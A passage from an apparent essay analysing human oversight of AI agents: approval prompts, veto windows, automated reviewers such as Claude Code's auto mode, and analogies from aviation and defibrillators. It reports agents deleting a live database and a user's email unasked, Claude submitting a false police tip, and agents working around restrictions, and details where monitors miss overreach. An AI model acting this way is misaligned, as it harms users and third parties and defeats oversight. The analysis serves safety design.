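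On the same assumption, most of the 3% of prompts that users reject must be for harmless actions. Even if users caught every harmful request, those would make up only 1 in 30 rejections. Users may reject the others by mistake, or because the command is slow, unnecessary or not what they wanted. The rejection rate is therefore also a poor measure of safety.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users still read some of what the agent shows them. Plans come up less often than commands, are easier to read and concern things users have opinions about, such as how a program should be organised. But rejecting a plan because of its design is different from noticing that it contains something dangerous, so the 39% rate doesn't show that users would catch a harmful plan.

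Some requests never reach the approver. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. 62% of users had turned off prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. If half of all harmful commands skip approval and approvers catch 13.6% of the rest, they stop 6.8% of harmful commands overall.

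### When a question is no longer worth asking

The measured catch rates show when a confirmation prompt is worth its cost. With the values from the earlier example (1 harmful proposal in 1,000, a loss of $5,000 and 30 cents per question), they give these results:

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Loss prevented per question |
|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan's participants who approved every action | $2.98 |
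| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | $0.85 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | $0.68 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $0.25 |

After 50 prompts, a question costs 30 cents and prevents 25 cents in losses, so the agent would do better to act without asking. At a catch rate of 5%, asking would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded $6,000 or if more than about 1 in 830 proposals were harmful.

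These values leave out false rejections. If a harmless action is worth $20 and an approver catches 13.6% of bad actions, asking her to confirm becomes a net loss once she wrongly rejects more than about 1.9% of harmless actions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts, but it is unclear how many of those rejections are wrong.

The cost of a question may also fall as the approver gets tired and answers faster. At $60 an hour, 18 seconds of her time costs 30 cents. If she clicks "approve" after two seconds, the question costs about 3 cents, and even a 5% catch rate makes it worthwhile. But if she is away from her desk and the agent has to wait an hour for her click, the delay will probably cost far more than her time.

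A person's approval is worth less if an automated reviewer has already checked the command. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewer would have let through. With the same values as before, also asking a person about every command would prevent about 3 cents in losses per question, a tenth of what each question costs.

The result changes when a mistake would be very expensive. If a harmful change to a company's live systems would cost $1 million, the same additional check would prevent an average of about $5.70 in losses per question, again assuming that 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves, even with the automated reviewer on.

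## Systems a person can only stop or override

An approver who catches only 5% of dangerous commands adds little protection, so developers may let the agent act while she watches. The work no longer waits for her, and she can still cancel, stop or override what the agent does, but she has to do so in time to prevent harm.

### The time budget

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to complete four steps in time:

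**notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm is done**

The time a person has to stop an action begins when she can first see it. At an approval gate with no time limit, she has unlimited time, because the action can't run until she approves it.

Suppose the finance manager's agent waits 30 seconds before sending each email, and she can cancel it during that time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the exact details of a request took a median of 23.4 seconds to judge it. If she is as fast as they were, she has less than 7 seconds left to notice the email and click "cancel". If she is on the phone and looks up after 10 seconds, the agent sends the accounts while she is still checking the address.

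Showing more information on the screen makes this worse. The volunteers needed 38.6 seconds with a full log, which is more than the 30-second delay allows, even if the manager starts at once. A designer who wants her to see the log has to lengthen the delay.

If an agent deletes a folder of invoices in two seconds, the folder is gone before the person supervising the agent can finish reading the command, even if she is watching when it starts. The designer has to delay the deletion, keep a copy or require confirmation, since training and a bigger stop button won't help.

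A coding agent caused a loss of this kind in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted the live database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it had decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

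With slower actions, any of the four steps can use up the time a person has to intervene. Summer Yue saw OpenClaw deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". A stop control needs to act on the software that runs the agent, not just send the model a message, and it should work on the device where the user sees the problem.

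People can also take too long to understand what a system is doing. Olson describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The copilot accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, but the pilots kept trying to land. They noticed that the aircraft was resisting them and tried to correct it, but they couldn't work out the cause and didn't know that they first had to disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

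### Which arrangements prevent harm

Designers can give a supervisor more time, help her notice sooner, or let her repair the damage.

| Arrangement | Time the person has | What she can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | The length of the window | Prevents the harm if she cancels in time |
| Continuous monitoring with a stop control | Until the current step is complete | Prevents later steps, but not the harm already done |
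| Alert on exceptions | From the alert until the harm | Prevents the harm only if the alert comes early enough |
| Reversal afterwards | Until the backup or undo period expires | Limits the harm |

A veto window works best for actions that nobody needs quickly. Delaying a deletion by two days requires little more than storage, but a customer with an urgent question can't wait two days for a reply. Railway already had a 48-hour window for deletions that users made on its website. In Railway's own account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the same deletion ran immediately, with no undo, when software requested it directly. The agent had found an access key on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion this way. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

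A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. When a live database disappears, customers will probably complain within the hour. If an agent deletes an archive that the firm opens once a year, 48 hours can pass before anyone misses it. Cancelling the deletion may also not prevent all the harm. If the database goes offline as soon as the 48 hours begin, the owner can save the data but loses business until she does.

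Continuous monitoring gives the person no extra time, but it can help when an agent works slowly and visibly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites and the tricks some sites use, such as hidden terms and manipulative defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised the agent. However, they focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. The usual display, which shows the agent's written plan beside the live web page, also divided their attention. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

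An alert saves the person from watching, but the software then has to recognise what deserves her attention. If the software also holds the action until she answers, it requires her approval only for the exceptions. In one mode of the coding tool Cursor, a model reviews the less routine actions and can block them, and only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at all. If the action continues during the alert, she still has limited time to intervene.

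Reversal has no such deadline at the start, but it can't prevent the first harm. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The car rental businesses still lost those 30 hours. Some effects can't be reversed at all. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents' actions by how far they can be undone, doesn't count a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

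Few agents have a good way to reverse what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems. Reversing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, is rarer still. The software has to record the effects of each decision as they happen, or nobody can tell later which actions need repair.

A careless reversal can also do new damage. If the finance manager restores her agent to its Monday morning state, it may have no record of an invoice it paid that afternoon, and may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated double payments and unauthorised forwarding of mail after such rollbacks. One remedy is a separate log of outside effects that the software checks before it repeats anything, but somebody must first identify which effects are irreversible.

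### Too early or too late: a study of air traffic control

A supervisor with plenty of time may still not know when to step in. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another, while controllers dealt only with exceptions. Before the system existed, Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested what the controllers' job would be like. They brought together four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. The group studied the proposed rules, received invented pages from future handbooks, then worked through incidents on a mock radar display.

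In the incident that Dekker and Woods report most fully, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. The aircraft had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reports had stopped too. The group couldn't agree where it would go. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, another expected it to circle near its destination, and the pilot doubted that most crews would fly on to their home base.

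One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might need twice the necessary space. Asking every aircraft to announce its moves would overwhelm an already busy controller. Taking control of only the nearest few could make things worse, because nobody knew what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning would contain little information, since the group didn't know what the silent aircraft would do. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

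Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention determines what kind is possible. If air traffic controllers step in early, they don't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so they have to restrict many of them, slow the traffic and justify this to pilots who see no problem. If they wait for better evidence, they have to give detailed orders to a few aircraft in a situation that is already getting worse, which is hard to do.

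An automatic alarm doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody has to choose when it sounds. A sensitive alarm goes off in many situations that would have resolved themselves, while a less sensitive one goes off when the problem is already serious. Experience may not help much either, because after a successful early intervention the controller can't tell whether anything would have gone wrong without it. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers may therefore drift back to waiting, until the next close call frightens them into acting early again.

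This exploratory study of an imagined system had six participants and no strict time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would fail. But even with time to discuss the problem, the experts did not agree on an intervention, which suggests that lack of time was not the only obstacle. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let problems escalate because they didn't know whether intervening would interfere with the automatic correction.

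People who supervise AI agents face a similar choice. When a test fails, a coding agent often finds the cause and fixes it without help. A user who stops the agent at the first error message loses that fix, but waiting may let it delete the test or change unrelated files. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine keep reporting how much difficulty it is having, instead of sounding an alarm when it can no longer cope. An agent could report, for example, that its third repair had failed and that its next attempt would change files outside the project.

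### How supervision weakens the supervisor

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a person monitoring an automated process may be badly prepared to take it over. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, including emergencies. But manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both fade without practice, and an emergency calls for more skill than normal work. A very reliable system, which rarely needs its operator, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

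Problems also become harder to notice. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making the operator write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

An operator also needs time to understand what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. Bainbridge therefore recommends a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. She writes that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

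Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and beginners may never learn to do the work they supervise. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's judgements, so if those judgements get worse, training could reinforce the behaviour that careless supervisors accept.

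The argument is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish how quickly people get worse at supervising agents, or whether they do so faster than people who approve each action, who also stop practising the work they delegate. Some of it comes from research on writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and building in deliberate pauses. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. A finance manager could similarly reconcile one account herself each month.

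### Why people choose it anyway

The 206 airline pilots in the survey preferred management by consent, but leaned towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not very critical. They knew automation could be hard to supervise. Of the pilots, 78.2% said it had surprised them at some time, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both.

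The earlier rule for when to ask shows why it makes sense to prefer management by exception for unimportant tasks. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful one causes a $500 loss, and the approver catches half of them. Asking her to confirm each proposal then prevents an average loss of 25 cents but costs 30 cents, so it isn't worthwhile. With a veto window, she might finish checking in time in only 30% of cases, which reduces the benefit to 7.5 cents. But if occasionally glancing at the notices costs 3 cents per proposal, the window is still worthwhile. If the loss is $5,000, asking is clearly better, with a net benefit of $2.20 per proposal, compared with 72 cents for the window.

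The preference for management by exception under time pressure is more troubling. It reduces the pilot's work when time is shortest, but a busy pilot has as little attention to spare for noticing the automation's mistakes as for giving consent.

As people gain experience with AI agents, they more often let the agent work without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

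Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users target their attention better because they no longer check harmless commands and have learned which signs of trouble matter.

The same figures could also mean that experienced users check less. Once users turn off approval for each action, they can no longer object by clicking "no" and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if users objected less often overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approval. On its service for outside developers, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks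 but 67% on complex ones, possibly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. Researchers could measure this by planting harmful actions in sessions that don't require approval and counting how many users interrupt in time.

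Replacing approval with the power to stop or override a system may reduce safety less than it seems, since testers who approved each command caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Most actions can also be repaired afterward. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions on its service for outside developers as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An interruption is most likely to come too late for those actions.

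The length of a turn also affects how well a person can oversee the agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake as it happens. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, beyond the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought people could watch effectively. The agent can partly compensate by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

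### What developers do when they supervise

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Most of them rarely watched an agent work. They put their effort into setting limits, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small tasks beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. Small tasks finish quickly and are easier to check, which may be why the developers saw little need to watch.

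When they did check on a running agent, they relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run or an overly long conversation. Stepping in often didn't work. One developer found that an agent given a correction "doesn't get back on track", and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Because interrupting an agent can mean starting over, a user who is unsure has a reason to let it finish.

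Reviewing the result was hard for a different reason. Developers understood the agent's code less well than their own, and after each correction they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that they used to cope:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
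- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar

The last shortcut provides the least checking in areas the person knows least about. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit".

These interviews fit the less flattering interpretation of the usage figures, but they can't confirm it. They took place in July and August 2025, before most of the period Anthropic studied. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants were also heavy users at well-resourced companies, and longer tasks might have led them to watch more closely.

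Reviewing code after an agent writes it can still prevent harm if nobody uses the code until the review is over. One developer who worked on large shared systems read and approved every line before it was added, so the code needed a person's confirmation before release. But the review covers only the code, so if the agent deleted a database or sent an email while writing it, the developer finds out afterwards, if at all.

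## Systems in which no person has a role

Many people who use coding agents neither approve actions nor watch for bad ones. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" for only one harmless command, so it doesn't mean that most users let the agent run unchecked.

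When no person has a role, an agent's actions may run as soon as the model requests them, or an automated reviewer may allow or block them. Both kinds of system get the same result on the do-nothing test, because their actions can run while the user is asleep. But an automated reviewer will probably stop the agent from deleting a live database, which a system with no check will allow.

### Running with no check

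Claude Code's bypass mode runs nearly all of the agent's requests immediately. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, warns that this mode offers no protection against planted instructions or unintended actions. It tells users to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as a container (a closed-off system inside the computer) without internet access. Using it there can be sensible, because the agent can damage only what the user can replace. The 25% figure doesn't show how many sessions ran in such environments.

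Even in bypass mode, Claude Code requires confirmation for a few actions. If the agent tries to delete the user's whole home folder, Claude Code prompts her first. If she doesn't answer within two minutes, it blocks the deletion and the agent continues with its other work. She is still in the loop for that one action, unless she has turned this prompt off too.

Standing rules can have almost the same effect as bypass mode. About 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had one allowing any program run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. These users may still see prompts about other actions, and may believe they are checking the agent's work.

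### How one automated reviewer works

Anthropic introduced "auto mode", an automated reviewer for Claude Code, in March 2026. The company illustrates it with a case from its incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent prepared a command to delete branches from a shared server.

The software first applies fixed rules. Reading and searching files need no review because they change nothing. Most edits inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect and undo them later. Narrow standing rules, such as one that allows a particular test, still apply, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones because they would let the most dangerous commands run without review. No rule allows the deletion of the shared branches, so it goes to the reviewer.

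The reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion, and a reviewer given that argument might accept it. The software also withholds the results of the agent's commands, because a web page or file could contain text planted to mislead the reviewer. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. A version given only the commands missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

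A fast stage then gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run. If the fast stage blocks an action, a slower stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The slower stage would block deleting the branches because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on her own computer.

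When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action doesn't run, just as it doesn't when a request at an approval gate goes unanswered.

The limit on repeated blocks relies on a person being available to step in. In the March version, a run with no user present ended when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working but still doesn't take the blocked action.

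### How often it is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the mistaken blocks but lets more overreach through. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, each harmful one costs $5,000, and each harmless one is worth $20. Without the slower stage, the reviewer would stop about one more harmful action, saving about $5,200, but would block about 810 more harmless ones, worth about $16,200. The slower stage is worth having at those values, but would not be if a harmful action cost $50,000.

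The 17% estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also find harder to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

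Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. It now runs on a newer model by default and can check whether a command would discard unsaved work. It is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the study of 1,053 testers, it missed 11% of the planted commands.

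These tests used different actions, so the figures don't show a steady improvement from 17% to 7%. The August announcement gives no new result for real overreach, the main problem Anthropic designed the reviewer to stop.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with instructions planted in the material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, attempts against its latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves.

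### Limits that nobody wrote down

An automated reviewer can compare an action only with what the user has said. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when the user leaves something out. They gave three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 128 maintenance tasks, many of which left the user's limits unclear. In one, the user wanted old experiment files deleted but didn't say whose. The task was intended to cover only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the reviewer allowed it.

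The reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked between 10% and 37% of the in-scope actions. The difference between the two blocking rates was not statistically significant for any product, so there is no clear evidence that the reviewers could distinguish the two kinds of action.

The reviewers were in a nearly impossible position, though. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

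| | Out-of-scope actions missed: limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the earlier values, and a loss of $20 for each harmless action blocked, Claude Code's reviewer would prevent $1.65 in losses per action but lose $8.39 in useful work if the user hasn't stated her limits, so she would be better off without it. If she has stated them, it would prevent $4.60 and lose 40 cents. This calculation exaggerates the cost of mistaken blocks, since an agent can often find another way to finish the task, but the reviewer's value still depends heavily on the user's instructions.

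Stronger models did not solve the problem. In Claude Code, a stronger reviewer model reduced misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused to give a verdict whenever the slower stage called it, and the software then blocked the action. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Withholding the results of commands also makes it harder for a reviewer to detect actions that exceed the user's limits. For example, a command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. When Yang and colleagues gave several models the user's limits but not these results, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they had the results. Anthropic still withholds results to keep planted text away from its reviewer.

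A user who had to approve the deletion of the experiment files would know that she meant only her own. When she leaves, the system no longer has that information unless she has written it down. She might still have approved the deletion, because she couldn't have seen whose files they were if the prompt showed only their names.

When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with written limits, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But the researchers had taken the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and the researchers didn't test incomplete sets.

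### The comparison from real use

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic scored harm from 0, for a reversible change in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

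Users chose their own mode, so this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic had said in March that automated review was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. If users followed that advice, they did more of their work on live databases under manual approval, which would then look worse even if both checks were equally good.

The gap could also come from how the safety systems flagged sessions. If serious harm was equally common in both modes but the systems flagged automated sessions 2.6 times as often, the extra flagged sessions would be mostly harmless and would lower the automated figure from 6.3% to 2.4%. The systems might flag automated sessions more often because a blocked command looks alarming in the record. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged.

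One difference probably makes automated review look worse than it is. The agent works longer without interruption in that mode, so each session may contain more chances for something to go wrong. The result is encouraging, but it can't establish that automated review more than halves serious harm. Anthropic could learn more from its change of default by comparing sessions from before and after the switch among people who had never chosen a mode.

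### From an option to the default

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as suitable for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and as "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

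By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval remained the default for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for runs started by a script or another program. If nobody is available to approve an action during such a run, Anthropic says the action doesn't go ahead unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it.

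Users who keep the default settings used to approve most commands and now approve very few. The main argument for this change is that people did a poor job of reviewing the commands they approved. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Some users of auto mode still require manual approval for certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents work through the night but reads their comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. Anthropic chose these customers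 for its own website, so their habits may not be typical, but the exceptions they make match the usual criteria for requiring confirmation.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. The cases include Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form and reaching restricted data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

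In the best-known case, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had tried to list the dangerous actions in advance but missed this one. A person reviewing the completed form could have seen without the list that the model was about to give the police false evidence.

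Requiring approval for outgoing forms would have held the tip even if nobody had been at work that day. The decision would also have been fairly easy, because the form was short and in plain English. Most people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment blocked a social media post described in similarly plain language. But a test that visits pages at random could produce a great many forms, and an approver would soon tire of reviewing them. A rule against submitting forms on outside websites would have taken less effort and stopped this tip without an approver.

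Nobody was likely to notice the mistake afterwards either, because the false tip left nothing missing at Anthropic. A user whose agent deletes her tax receipts, by contrast, will eventually look for them. The police found out only when the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

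Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This is a problem for automated reviewers that block an action and let the agent continue, because they rely on the agent to look for a permitted alternative. Anthropic uses a stricter response in its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access.

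The false tip involved neither, since the task was to use real web pages. By the time Anthropic published the October report, it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably detect such behaviour.

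## The same task with and without confirmation: defibrillators, cars and weapons

The effect of a confirmation step is hard to measure in coding agents, because users choose the mode themselves and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Some other machines allow a closer comparison. Manufacturers sell defibrillators with and without a shock button, Tesla let drivers turn off the confirmation step for lane changes, and the Patriot air defence system can launch missiles with or without an operator's approval.

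### Defibrillators with and without a shock button

A defibrillator gives a person in cardiac arrest an electric shock that can restore a normal heartbeat. The portable kind found in stations and offices analyses the heart's rhythm by itself and prepares a shock only if the rhythm calls for one. A semi-automatic model then gives the shock only if the rescuer presses a button, while a fully automatic model warns everyone to stand clear and gives it without any action from the rescuer. The names are easy to confuse. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, a review of fully automatic devices in hospitals, uses "automated" for the kind that needs an operator and "automatic" for the kind that doesn't.

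The defibrillator's button gives the rescuer a chance to check whether anybody is touching the patient and might get a shock too, which the machine mostly can't detect. Pressing it doesn't confirm the diagnosis. An untrained person can't read a heart rhythm, and the device doesn't require her to.

It also gives her a chance to hesitate, and the delay could kill the patient. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, cite estimates that a shock within the first minute succeeds in 85% of cases and that each further minute without treatment lowers survival by 10%. They tested both kinds of device on 236 first-year medical students in Aachen, Germany, in their first weeks of study. Each student used a training device that gave no current on a manikin in a mock cardiac arrest. The students repeated the test a week later, after a 15-minute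 lecture.

| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 118 | 118 |
| Average time to shock before the lecture | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Average time to shock after the lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |
| Students who gave a shock safely before the lecture | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Students who gave a shock safely after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Students who gave no shock after the lecture | 0 | 3 |

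The students were faster when they had to press the button, both before and after the lecture. The automatic device was designed to wait three seconds longer, which explains only part of the difference. Beckers and colleagues suspect that the software and the timing of the voice prompts explain the rest.

The three students who gave no shock all had the fully automatic device. Its voice prompts confused them, and they turned it off while trying to press a shock button that didn't exist. Removing the confirmation button therefore introduced a new way to fail, although three failures with this device and none with the other could easily be due to chance.

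The safety figures after the lecture count missed shocks as failures. All 115 students who gave a shock with the automatic device did so safely, while 5 of the 118 with the button were touching the manikin when they pressed it. A missed shock is usually much worse than an accidental shock to a rescuer, so the failures behind the automatic device's 97.5% and the button's 95.8% aren't equally serious.

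Whether the patient gets a shock at all matters more than a delay of a few seconds. If survival falls by ten percentage points a minute, the automatic device's extra 4.6 seconds lower the patient's chance of survival by about 0.8 points. Suppose half of the patients who get a prompt shock survive, and nobody survives without one. The automatic device would then be the better choice if it prevented one missed shock in every 65 emergencies. All 118 students with a button used it after the lecture, but a sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. Medical students with a manikin are also likely to be calmer than someone whose spouse has just collapsed.

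Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, made the safety test harder by having a bystander hold the manikin's upper arm, so the rescuer had to notice the bystander and get them to let go. They randomly gave each of 176 untrained people one of the two devices. The analysis included 150 of them, after exclusions for technical problems and departures from the protocol.

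| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 82 | 68 |
| Bystander safe | 23% | 37% |
| Rescuer and bystander both safe | 18% | 34% |

The difference for the bystander alone could be chance (p = 0.07), but the combined result was statistically significant (p = 0.03). If the button had worked as a safety check, the semi-automatic device should have protected more bystanders. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic device gave extra instructions, and that people with a button to press paid less attention to the bystander. Neither device did well, since someone was touching the manikin during most shocks.

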